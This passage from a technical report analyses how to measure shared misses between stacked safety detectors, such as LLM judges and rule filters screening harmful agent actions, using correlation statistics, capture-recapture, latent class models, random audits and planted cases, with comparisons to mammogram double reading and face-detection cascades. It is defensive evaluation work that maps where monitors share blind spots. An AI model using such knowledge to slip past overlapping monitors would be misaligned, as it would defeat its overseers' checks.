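Q is 0.88 for the two judges and −0.08 for the rules and the judge. Q is 1 whenever one stage misses only cases that the other also misses, even if the other misses many more. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed on 323 inputs and another failed on all of those and 613 more. Q for that pair is 1, while φ is 0.59.

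Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The two judges are both right or both wrong on 500 of the 560 actions, or 89.3%. Since each is right about 89% of the time, they would agree on 81.1% if their misses were independent. Kappa is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess, (89.3 − 81.1) / (100 − 81.1) = 0.43. Kappa equals φ when the miss rates are equal. Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap because most of it comes from cases that both stages catch. For example, the rules and the judge agree on 78.6% of actions, but that is slightly less than the 78.9% expected by chance.

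Researchers who combine classifiers also use two simple shares of all cases. The double-fault rate is the share that both members get wrong, which on harmful cases is the joint miss rate. The disagreement rate is the share that exactly one gets wrong. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, notes that an exact identity connects them:

average miss rate = double-fault rate + ½ × disagreement rate

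For the two judges, the double-fault rate of 5.2% plus half the disagreement rate of 10.7% gives an average miss rate of about 10.5%. A tester who knows the average miss rate and the double-fault rate can therefore calculate the disagreement rate, so measuring it adds no information. Disagreement alone can also mislead, since two poor detectors may disagree more often than two good ones just because they make more mistakes.

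| Statistic | If misses are independent | Two judges | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage's conditional miss rate | Its overall rate, 10.5% | 49% | 9.3% |
| Observed / predicted joint misses | 1 | 4.7 | 0.89 |
| φ | 0 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 15.2 | 0.86 |
| Yule's Q | 0 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Double-fault rate | 1.1% and 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
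| Disagreement rate | 18.9% and 21.1% | 10.7% | 21.4% |

### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

None of these figures directly answers a designer who has paid for two layers and wants to know how much protection the second has bought. Yang proposes converting the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. If k independent stages each missed a share g of harmful cases, their joint miss rate would be g^k. Solving for k gives

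n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the stages' own miss rates (for two stages, the square root of their product). If two stages each miss 10%, a joint miss rate of 1% makes them worth 2 layers, 3.2% makes them worth 1.5, and 10% makes them worth 1.

The two judges are equivalent to ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32 independent layers. The rules and the judge are equivalent to 2.06, slightly above 2 because they share slightly fewer misses than independence predicts. Unlike φ, this measure also works for stacks of more than two layers. For example, three judges from the same vendor were equivalent to 1.47 independent layers.

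Complete overlap does not always give a value of 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best stage, and if the stages differ, that is below the geometric mean. The floor is therefore

n_floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor, which is the value at complete overlap, is 1.00 for the Haiku and Opus judges and 1.06 for the rules and the judge. It is 1.31 for the GPT-5.5 and Haiku judges, whose miss rates are 1.4% and 10.5%. Their observed value of 1.40 looks better than the 1.32 for Haiku and Opus, but 0.31 of the 0.40 above 1 comes from the difference in their accuracy. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every value, along with the value's position on a scale from 0 at the floor (complete overlap) to 1 at the number of layers (independence). On that scale, the GPT-5.5 and Haiku judges score 0.13, Haiku and Opus 0.32, and the rules and the judge 1.06.

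A higher number of equivalent layers does not always mean better protection. Two independent stages that each miss half of all attacks count as 2 layers and let through 25%, whereas two identical stages that each miss 5% count as 1 layer and let through only 5%. The number also changes with the stages' miss rates, even if the correlation stays the same. If two judges each missed 1% instead of 10.5% and their φ stayed at 0.43, they would count as only 1.18 layers, and their joint miss rate would be 44 times the product of their individual miss rates.

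Industrial safety engineers have a related measure called the beta factor. Machines that must shut down safely often have two or more redundant channels, each able to do the job alone, and a common-cause failure disables several at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, collect definitions from several industries. The nuclear industry's definition requires the failures to be a direct result of a shared cause, and to exist together or within a short time. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from such causes. If two channels each fail with probability p,

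P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers misses that coincide by chance. Fitting the model to the two judges gives a β of about 0.46. This is slightly below their conditional miss rate of 0.49, which also includes chance overlaps. For the rules and the judge, the best fit is a β of zero, because the model cannot represent misses that overlap less than chance would produce.

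More overlap gives a higher β and a lower number of equivalent layers. The basic β model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, so it assigns the same common-cause rate to three channels as to two. It therefore predicts little benefit from a third detector, even one that catches some of the cases the other two both miss.

Engineers often estimate β without counting joint failures. Govardhan Rao et al. describe one such method, from the international standard IEC 61508-6, which uses a checklist of 37 questions about the design and its safeguards. The resulting β is a judgement about how well the channels are protected from shared causes. The judges' figure of 0.46, by contrast, comes from their recorded misses, and it includes misses that occur simply because an action is hard for both.

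### How far can a small count be trusted?

The joint count is usually the smallest number in the table, so it is the least certain. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The exact Clopper-Pearson method calculates this range from the binomial distribution and remains valid for very small counts. For the two judges' 29 joint misses in 560 cases, the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 7.4%, far above the 1.1% that the multiplication rule predicts. For the 7 joint misses of the rules and the judge, the interval runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, which includes the predicted 1.4% but also rates almost twice as high.

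Conditional miss rates are less certain than the size of the test set suggests, because they are calculated only from the cases that the other stage missed. The Opus judge missed 9.3% of the 75 actions that the rules missed. The exact confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 18%, which includes the judge's overall miss rate of 10.5% and also rates well above it. Adding more attacks that the rules catch would not narrow this interval.

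Filters can have joint misses even when a test finds none. In one of Yang's three collections of cases, the rules shared no misses with any of the judges across 129 harmful actions. If the true joint miss rate were 2.3%, a sample of 129 would still contain no joint misses about 5% of the time, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The two-sided 95% interval extends to 2.8%. When a test finds no joint misses, the rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper limit as 3 divided by the number of cases. To show with this confidence that a joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses.

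The rules missed only 8 of those 129 actions. A judge that independently missed 10% of actions would miss 0.8 of those 8 on average, so finding no joint misses is unsurprising. Even a judge with a true miss rate of 30% on such actions would catch all eight about 6% of the time. The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed cases, which include no joint misses.

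Correlation estimates from small tests can also be very uncertain. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured φ between pairs of safeguards using 100 harmful requests, and the typical confidence interval was 0.34 wide. With an interval that wide, an estimate of 0.2 is compatible with anything from almost no correlation to a substantial one.

### Why a non-significant correlation does not show independence

A two-by-two table is usually tested against the hypothesis that the misses are independent. Fisher's exact test keeps the table's totals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the observed one. A very small probability is evidence of dependence. If many pairs are tested, some will look dependent by chance, so Yang used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The two judges' misses were clearly dependent,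 but the test found no significant dependence between those of the rules and the Opus judge.

However, a non-significant result only means that the test failed to find a dependence, and a test on ten cases would almost never find one. For the rules and the judge, the 90% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.37 to 1.79, so a miss by the rules could raise the odds of a miss by the judge by almost 80% or cut them by more than half.

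An equivalence test requires evidence of near-independence instead of assuming it. The tester first decides how much dependence would be too small to matter, and then claims near-independence only if the data rule out anything larger. Yang set the limits at odds ratios of 0.5 and 2. A pair of layers passes at the 5% level only if its whole 90% interval lies between them. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided 5% tests, one against each limit. The rules and the judge failed because their interval extends below 0.5. They could not have passed with so few joint misses, because the interval would have been wider than the permitted range even if the estimated odds ratio had been exactly 1.

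The failure was on the harmless side, because an odds ratio below 1 means that the stages tend to miss different cases. The designer of an OR system could reasonably test only the upper limit, and this pair's interval stays below 2. But the designer would have to choose a one-sided test before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could pick whichever limit the results satisfied, and with several pairs, one may satisfy it by luck.

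The choice of statistic matters too. Yang also tested whether φ was between −0.30 and 0.30, and all four pairs of the rules with a judge passed. As a control, Yang ran the same test on pairs of judges already known to be dependent. One of those pairs also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang discarded the test. That pair passed because of the ceiling on φ. The GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 cases and the other judge missed 95, so even if all 8 had been among the 95, φ would have been only 0.27.

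### A pooled table can conceal overlap

Even an accurate φ near zero may be an average over different kinds of cases. One of Yang's collections contains 87 harmful actions from areas such as cloud computing, which the rules were not written to cover. The rules missed 46 of these and the Opus judge missed one. On the other 473 actions, the rules missed 29 and the judge missed 58. If misses were independent within each group, we would expect about 4 joint misses in total, compared with 7.9 if they were independent in the pooled table. The actual count was 7, slightly below the pooled prediction but well above the within-group one.

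The two detectors are weak in different places, which is an advantage and helped keep the pooled φ near zero. But among actions of the same kind, a miss by the rules may still make a miss by the judge more likely. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the comparisons made within each collection, is 2.18 for this pair, while the pooled odds ratio is 0.86. With so few joint misses, the 2.18 is not significantly different from 1 either. A deployer whose traffic contained few cloud actions could still see more overlap than the pooled table suggests, so separate tables for each type of case are worth reporting, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended.

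### Do diversity statistics predict how well a group performs?

Machine-learning researchers once hoped to use such statistics to choose which classifiers to combine. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten of them. Four (Q, correlation, disagreement and double fault) apply to pairs of classifiers, and the other six describe a whole group. One of the six, difficulty, is the variance across cases in the share of classifiers that are right, which is close to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another, generalised diversity, is 1 − p(2)/p(1), where p(1) is the chance that a randomly chosen classifier fails and p(2) is the chance that two randomly chosen classifiers both fail. The ratio p(2)/p(1) is an average conditional miss rate. Generalised diversity is 0.51 for the two judges and 0.90 for the rules and the judge.

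Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how closely each statistic tracked the improvement of a majority vote over the best single member. They first generated artificial classifiers with equal accuracy and nearly equal dependence between all pairs, and the rank correlations were all above 0.93 in absolute value. They then listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 objects right. Dependence could now differ from pair to pair, and the correlation fell to about 0.52 for most of the statistics.

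The correlation between diversity and improvement was weaker still with real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours, and the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in size. Some had the wrong sign, so that more double faults went with a larger improvement. The two researchers concluded that seeking diversity was sensible but that nobody yet knew how to measure it in a way that helped to build better groups. They suggested several possible reasons for the weak results, including that the improvements were small to begin with. Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten statistics on two data sets and found reasonable correlations with the accuracy of majority voting only for double fault and difficulty.

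Kim examined the same question with 30 language models answering multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of the 4,060 possible trios. The diversity statistics largely reflected the models' accuracy, which accounted for 86% of the variation in double fault and 92% in disagreement. After Kim adjusted for accuracy, only double fault was consistently correlated with the benefit of voting (−0.43 in the main analysis), and it was barely better than chance at identifying which trios would beat their best member.

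These results concern majority votes, which can fail in ways that an OR system can't. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example in which two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the vote is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, yet diversity, as measured by entropy, is at its maximum for both groups. In an OR system, either group would catch every harmful case, because each has a member that always flags it. Kim calculated how often at least one model in each group was right, and for every group this rate was higher than the best model's accuracy. Someone taking a quiz can't benefit from this without knowing which model to believe. An OR system gets the full benefit on harmful cases but raises more false alarms.

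In a two-stage OR system, the double-fault rate on harmful cases is the joint miss rate, but with three stages the pairwise rates don't determine the joint rate. Suppose that each of three filters misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items and that every pair shares exactly 10 misses, as independence would predict. All three filters might miss the same 10 items, or each pair might share a different 10, leaving none that all three miss. The joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 1%, and finding it requires counting the items that all three filters missed.

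## How can shared misses be estimated when nobody knows what was missed?

When every stage clears an attack, it looks the same in the logs as harmless traffic, and the defender may never learn of it. Ordinary records therefore lack the count of joint misses, which is one cell of the two-by-two table. A defender can try to estimate that count from the overlap in what the stages catch, or search for misses among the cleared cases.

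### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets checked. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when the level of a certain protein in a man's blood is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only people who test positive makes a test look more sensitive than it is.

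Suppose a filter flags 80 of 100 attacks, and analysts investigate only what it flags. They know only about attacks the filter caught, so its miss rate appears to be zero. If they discover 2 of the other 20 attacks, the miss rate appears to be 2 in 82, or 2.4%, when it is actually 20%. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

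Adding detectors does not remove the bias if only the cases they flag get checked. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and a program read each mammogram, and a case counted as negative if none of them recommended further tests. If all three missed a cancer, the woman would have been recorded as healthy.

In a cascade, the same bias distorts the records of the later stages. In the earlier example of two detectors with the same hard class, B misses 3.6% of the attacks that A catches and 67.6% of those that A misses. If A forwards only what it flags, B's record reflects only the 3.6% miss rate.

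*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, which takes the proportion of diseased people among those checked and applies it to unchecked people with the same test result. For example, if analysts check a random tenth of the messages a filter cleared and find 2 attacks, they estimate 20 in all. But a random tenth of 20 attacks will contain none about 12% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. Good detectors are designed to produce few false negatives, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* reports from simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few.

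### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists apply the same arithmetic to lists of patients or deaths, and a defender can apply it to two detectors that both examine all the traffic.

Suppose detector A flags 80 true attacks, detector B flags 70, and 56 attacks appear on both lists. A has caught 56 of B's 70, or 80%. If A also catches 80% of all attacks, its 80 catches imply that there were 100. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France* gives the formula:

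total = A's catches × B's catches / shared catches = 80 × 70 / 56 = 100

A and B both caught 56 attacks, A alone caught 24, and B alone caught 14, for a total of 94. The estimate for attacks that both missed is 6. A shortcut in *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives the same answer directly by multiplying the two solo counts and dividing by the shared count, 24 × 14 / 56 = 6.

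The weak step is inferring that A catches 80% of all attacks because it caught 80% of the attacks B caught. This assumes that A does equally well on the attacks B missed. If there were really 120 attacks, the two lists could be the same, and both detectors would have missed 26 attacks. A's miss rate would be 33% instead of 20%, and B's 42% instead of 30%. The estimate of 6 in 100 already assumes the multiplication rule (20% × 30%), so it can't be evidence that the rule holds.

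The size of the error depends on the odds ratio between the two detectors' misses. Rearranging its definition gives

joint misses = odds ratio × (A only × B only / shared catches)

so every assumed odds ratio gives a different answer from the same 94 detections.

| Assumed odds ratio | Joint misses | Total attacks | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 2 | 12 | 106 | 11% |
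| 4.3 | 26 | 120 | 22% |
| 15.2 | 91 | 185 | 49% |

The last row uses the odds ratio of the Haiku and Opus judges in Yang's study. The two judges had 29 joint misses, but without the labels, capture-recapture would have estimated about 2 (30 × 30 / 471).

Positive dependence is common in medical records too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis for the national database are often the people who notify the other registers. A case they overlook is missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Negative dependence makes it too high. Two lists aren't enough to tell which kind of dependence is present, so the review recommends at least three.

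Three detectors give seven observable counts, one for each pattern of flags except "no flags". *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes eight statistical models for three lists, which differ in the pairs of lists they treat as dependent. A model that includes all three pairs needs all seven counts. It also requires the odds ratio between A and B to be the same among the cases C caught as among those C missed. Nobody can check this assumption, because the number of cases missed by all three detectors is unknown.

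Someone must also confirm that each flag is a true attack and match the two lists correctly. All attacks should be equally easy to catch, or the analyst should make separate estimates for different types. If two detectors are obviously dependent, merging them may be better than comparing them. The Bohol study combined two closely linked sets of official records into one source and compared that with church records. A defender could similarly count two judges built on the same language model as one detector.

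### Latent class models

Unlike capture-recapture, latent class models don't need somebody to confirm every flag, because they treat the true status of each case as an unknown (the "latent class") and estimate the error rates and the share of harmful cases together. In medicine, researchers use them when no test is reliable enough to be the gold standard, the reference used to decide who is ill.

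The best-known design is Hui and Walter's, from 1980. It applies two tests to two populations, such as two herds of cattle. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests err independently once the true status is fixed. In the terms used for detectors, let π be the share of harmful cases in a stream, m_A and m_B the miss rates, and f_A and f_B the false-alarm rates. Then

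P(both flag) = π(1 − m_A)(1 − m_B) + (1 − π)f_A f_B

and similar expressions give the other three results. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each stream supplies three free numbers, and two streams supply six. The unknowns are two miss rates, two false-alarm rates and two values of π, which also makes six. With one stream, there would be five unknowns and only three numbers.

If the tests are dependent, the formula needs two more unknowns. Vacek showed in 1985 that leaving them out when the dependence is positive makes both tests look more accurate than they are. With c₁ as the covariance on harmful cases and c₀ as the covariance on harmless ones,

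P(both flag) = π[(1 − m_A)(1 − m_B) + c₁] + (1 − π)[f_A f_B + c₀]

The same terms raise the probability that both detectors clear a case and lower the probability that only one does. c₁ is the covariance in Littlewood and Strigini's equation for the joint miss rate.

| Design | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
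| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Two tests, three populations | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 13 |

*Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* gives the 13 in the last row, and notes that a researcher must then supply outside information on at least six of the unknowns. Adding a third population doesn't solve the problem, although the third row makes it look as if it would. Every population is a mixture of the same two groups in different proportions, so the third mostly repeats the information from the other two.

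Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) dealt with the shortage using Bayesian methods. The researcher first states which values of each unknown are plausible, as a probability distribution, and the data then narrow these down. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* adds Dendukuri and Joseph's covariance terms for two blood tests that measure the same biological process, and allows only positive values. Stating the distribution makes the assumption about dependence explicit, but where the data can't determine a covariance, the answer still depends on the researcher's initial judgement, however many cases are added. Others try several values instead. *A comparison of frequentist and Bayesian methods for meta-analysis* fixes the covariance at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% of its maximum and reports how the results change.

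Albert and Dodd warned that the data often can't show which assumption is right. As a summary by the US National Institutes of Health puts their finding, the estimated error rates are sensitive to how the model treats dependence, yet it is nearly impossible to tell the competing models apart. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, were writing about diagnostic tests, but the detectors A and B show the same problem. Suppose the 94 attacks they caught came from a stream of 10,000 messages, and that in a second stream of 10,000 every count of flagged messages was twice as high. Two explanations fit both streams perfectly, each with no false alarms:

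| | Independent misses | Dependent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the two streams | 100 and 200 | 120 and 240 |
| A's miss rate | 20% | 33% |
| B's miss rate | 30% | 42% |
| Joint miss rate | 6% | 22% |

A Hui-Walter analysis would return the left-hand column because it assumes independence. Collecting more messages would make that answer more precise but no more likely to be true. These models treat agreement between detectors as a sign of accuracy, so they count shared mistakes as evidence that the detectors are accurate.

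Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had a language model judge each item several times and compared latent class estimates with human labels in 42 settings. The latent class model that ignored correlation between repeated judgements underestimated the total error rate in all 42. On a balanced set of items, adding a single correlation parameter brought the coverage of the 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate close to the stated level, with 90% of them containing the value from human labels.

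*Detecting Schistosoma infections in endemic countries* fitted models with five different sets of assumptions about dependence to results from three tests for a parasitic disease in Madagascar, and all five gave similar error rates. That agreement is reassuring only if one of the five is roughly right. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that researchers who know which tests are dependent can estimate accuracy considerably better than by assuming independence. They also cite evidence that the usual checks of model fit don't reliably identify those tests. Because language models share training data and methods, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows their errors to depend on each other in any way, and gives the range of answers that remain possible instead of a single estimate.

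### Two readers of the same mammogram

Breast screening partly avoids this problem, because a cancer that both readers miss is often found later. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 women screened at 22 centres between 2012 and 2014. They included only women whose second reader did not know the first reader's decision. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors found it at that screen, at the next one, or in between.

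Among women attending for the first time, 1,279 had cancer by this definition:

| | Reader 2 does not recall | Reader 2 recalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 does not recall | 461 | 80 | 541 |
| Reader 1 recalls | 51 | 687 | 738 |
| Total | 512 | 767 | 1,279 |

Reader 2 failed to recall 40% of these women overall, but 85% of those whom Reader 1 had also failed to recall. If the misses had been independent, there would have been about 217 joint misses instead of 461 (φ = 0.79). Capture-recapture, using only the cancers that at least one reader flagged, would have estimated about 6 joint misses (51 × 80 / 687).

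The gap between 6 and 461 overstates the readers' errors, because some of the 461 cancers were probably invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the screen. At least 74 were found before the next screen, since only 387 were found at it, but even some of those 74 may have grown quickly in between. The table doesn't show how many a better reader would have spotted. However, there may be further joint misses that the study could not include, because it counted 4,641 women with no data from a next screen as free of cancer.

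The overlap between a radiologist and a program can also be substantial. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared radiologist and program scores in three collections of mammograms. The correlations were 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45 on cancers and between 0.07 and 0.29 on healthy cases. Correlations between scores are not the same as φ for misses, but one collection allows a rough count of shared misses. At one setting, the program missed 15% of 119 cancerous images and the radiologists missed about 24%. When the program cleared images before the radiologists read them, the pair caught 69.7%. Their combined miss rate of 30.3% is 8.4 points less than the sum of the separate miss rates, so both must have missed about 8.4% of the images. If the misses were independent, multiplying the separate rates would give the shared miss rate,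 which would be 3.6%.

Dependence can also arise when one reader sees another's findings. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found that second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they knew about it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed second readers the marks that a first reader, human or AI, had made on the images. The second readers missed the cancer in 32 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of the 316 where the first reader had found it. Part of that difference must come from the difficulty of the images and part from the marks, but the design can't separate the two. Language models can be influenced in the same way. In a small analysis cited by Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a model gave every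 diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Anyone measuring overlap should therefore record each verdict before revealing the others.

### Random audits

The safest way to learn about joint misses is to have human experts or a much better test examine a random sample of the cases that every stage cleared. In a cascade, the defender can also send a random 1% of the cases that the first stage cleared through all the later stages. This shows how many of the first stage's misses the later stages would have caught, but it doesn't show the joint misses, so the first check is still necessary.

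Knowing the true status of even a small percentage of cases can help the statistical models. When Albert and Dodd used such data in a follow-up paper, the estimated error rates hardly depended on the assumed form of dependence, according to the National Institutes of Health summary. When harm is rare, though, a small percentage of cases may include no harmful ones.

Suppose that out of a million messages a stack flags 1,000, all of them real attacks, and clears 999,000. Experts check 3,000 of the cleared messages at random and find no attacks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of cleared messages that are attacks is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. But 0.1% of 999,000 is 999 attacks, about as many as the stack caught, so the audit is compatible with a joint miss rate of 50%. Showing that the joint miss rate is below 10% would take about 27,000 checked messages with no attacks among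 them, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 297,000. On a labelled test set, 3,000 cases were enough for a limit of 0.1% because all of them were harmful, but almost all the messages in this audit are harmless.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the experts' time by having them check a larger share of the suspicious messages. For example, the defender might separate 9,000 cleared messages that came close to being flagged from the other 990,000, and check 3,000 of each. If the experts find 10 attacks in the suspicious group and none in the other, the estimate for the suspicious group is 30 attacks, because they checked a third of it. But the upper limit for the larger group is still 0.1%, or 990 attacks. Stratifying helps find misses to learn from, but it does much less to rule out attacks that every stage cleared with confidence, so some of the sample must always come from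 messages that look harmless.

Testing whether two stages err independently also takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals check a doctor and a language model against the true diagnosis before adopting the model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%, about half as often. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and treating the audit as too small if the confidence interval includes that limit. At these error rates, an independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

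### Planted cases

A defender who can't wait for rare attacks can plant harmless imitations in the stream and see which stages flag them. Every planted case has a known label, so 3,000 of them give as much information about misses as 3,000 real attacks of the same kinds would. The defender has to record the verdict of every stage, including stages that would normally be skipped after an earlier one cleared the case, and remove the planted cases before anybody acts on them.

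Planted cases can also test the experts who audit cleared messages. If the experts recognise 80% of the planted attacks they review and find no attacks in 3,000 cleared messages, the upper bound on the rate of missed attacks is about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This correction assumes that real attacks are no harder for the experts to recognise than planted ones, which may be false if the experts overlook the same kinds of attack as the filters' policy.

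The results can also improve a capture-recapture estimate. If planted attacks show an odds ratio of 4 between the misses of A and B, the estimate of 6 joint misses among real attacks becomes 24. But people can plant only the kinds of attack they have thought of. If the real stream includes new kinds that are hard for both detectors, the true number will be higher, and only the random audit has a chance of finding them.

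## How do face-detection cascades keep misses from accumulating?

A person can count the faces in a test photograph, so nobody has to estimate how many a face detector missed. Computer vision researchers have therefore been able to build long cascades and measure every stage on labelled pictures. These cascades follow the AND rule, so each added stage is another chance to lose a face. Yet *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a 38-stage detector that still found over 90% of the faces in a standard test.

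### How the Viola-Jones detector works

The detector looks for upright faces seen from the front. It moves a square window across the picture and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. The first scan uses a window 24 pixels wide, and each later scan uses one a quarter larger than the last. The standard test set, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, has 130 pictures with 507 faces. Scanning it produces 75 million windows, or about 578,000 per picture, and nearly all of them contain no face.

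Each feature is a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles in the window. One compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. A small window has more than 180,000 possible features. To compute them quickly, the program first builds a table, called the integral image, of the total brightness above and to the left of each pixel. It can then find the total for a rectangle of any size from four entries.

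Even the best detectors that use a single feature and cut-off are wrong on 10% to 30% of the training examples, so Viola and Jones combine them with AdaBoost, a standard learning method. In each round, AdaBoost picks the feature and cut-off with the lowest error, then gives the examples that this choice got wrong more weight in the next round. A finished stage takes a weighted vote of the chosen features and passes a window on if the vote reaches a threshold.

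AdaBoost's usual threshold treats misses and false alarms alike. Viola and Jones lower it until the stage keeps almost every face, even though this lets through many false alarms. With only two features, a stage can keep all the faces in a validation set (labelled examples held back from training) while rejecting 60% of non-face windows. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones also adapt the learning method to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms.

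The cascade rejects a window as soon as it fails any stage, so the later stages never process it. The cascade classifies a window as a face only if it passes all 38 stages.

### Size, speed and accuracy

The published detector has 6,061 features. The first five stages have 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features, and later stages have more. Because the first two stages reject most windows, the detector computes only about 10 features for an average window. It processed a 384 by 288 pixel image in 0.067 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium III, about 15 times as fast as the Rowley, Baluja and Kanade detector and about 600 times as fast as the Schneiderman and Kanade detector.

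The Viola-Jones detector's accuracy depends on how many false detections the user will accept. Over the whole test set, it found 76.1% of the faces with 10 false detections, 88.4% with 31, 92.9% with 95 and 93.9% with 167. With 65 false detections, it found 92.0%, while Schneiderman and Kanade's much slower detector found 94.4%.

To find more faces, Viola and Jones first loosen the threshold of the last stage. Once that stage accepts everything, they remove it and loosen the one before it. They have to work backwards because no setting of the last stage can recover a face that an earlier stage rejected.

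### The arithmetic of ten stages

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give the rates for a cascade of K stages as two products:

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K and F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Each stage of a cascade keeps some share of the faces and non-faces that reach it, and multiplying these shares gives the share that the whole cascade keeps. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, of the non-faces. At 578,000 windows per picture, that leaves three or four false detections in each picture. In a longer cascade, each stage must keep a larger share of faces to reach the same total. With 38 stages, each must keep 99.7% of the faces that reach it for the cascade to keep 90%.

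These products are exact, because each rate describes only what reached that stage, as the chain rule requires. If a tester instead runs each stage alone on every window, the products are correct only if the stages err independently. The same ten individual results are then compatible with very different cascades:

| Errors of the ten stages | Faces kept | Non-faces kept, per million |
|---|---|---|
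| Independent | 90.4% | 6 |
| Coincident | 99% | 300,000 |
| Never shared by all (non-faces) or by any two (faces) | 90% | 0 |

Like any AND system, a cascade loses fewer faces when its stages miss the same ones, but it also accepts more non-faces when their false alarms overlap. With ten stages, the harm from overlapping false alarms far outweighs the benefit of overlapping misses. If all ten stages accept the same 30% of non-faces, the last nine remove none of them, and that entire 30% becomes false detections.

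### Training each stage on what the others let through

Viola and Jones prevent this overlap of false alarms by choosing different non-face examples to train each stage. The first stage learns from random windows without faces. They then run it over 9,544 pictures without faces, which contain about 350 million windows in all, and train the second stage on up to 10,000 windows that the first stage wrongly accepts. The third stage learns from windows that the first two both wrongly accept, and so on. Every stage uses the same 4,916 faces and their mirror images.

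Each new stage therefore learns to reject the windows that all the earlier stages mistook for faces, and a false-alarm rate of 30% means that it keeps 30% of those windows. Suppose instead that every stage learned from random windows and kept 30% of all non-faces, but that each later stage kept 80% of the non-faces that had passed the earlier ones. Ten stages would then keep 0.3 × 0.8⁹, or about 4%, of non-faces, which is 40,000 in a million instead of 6.

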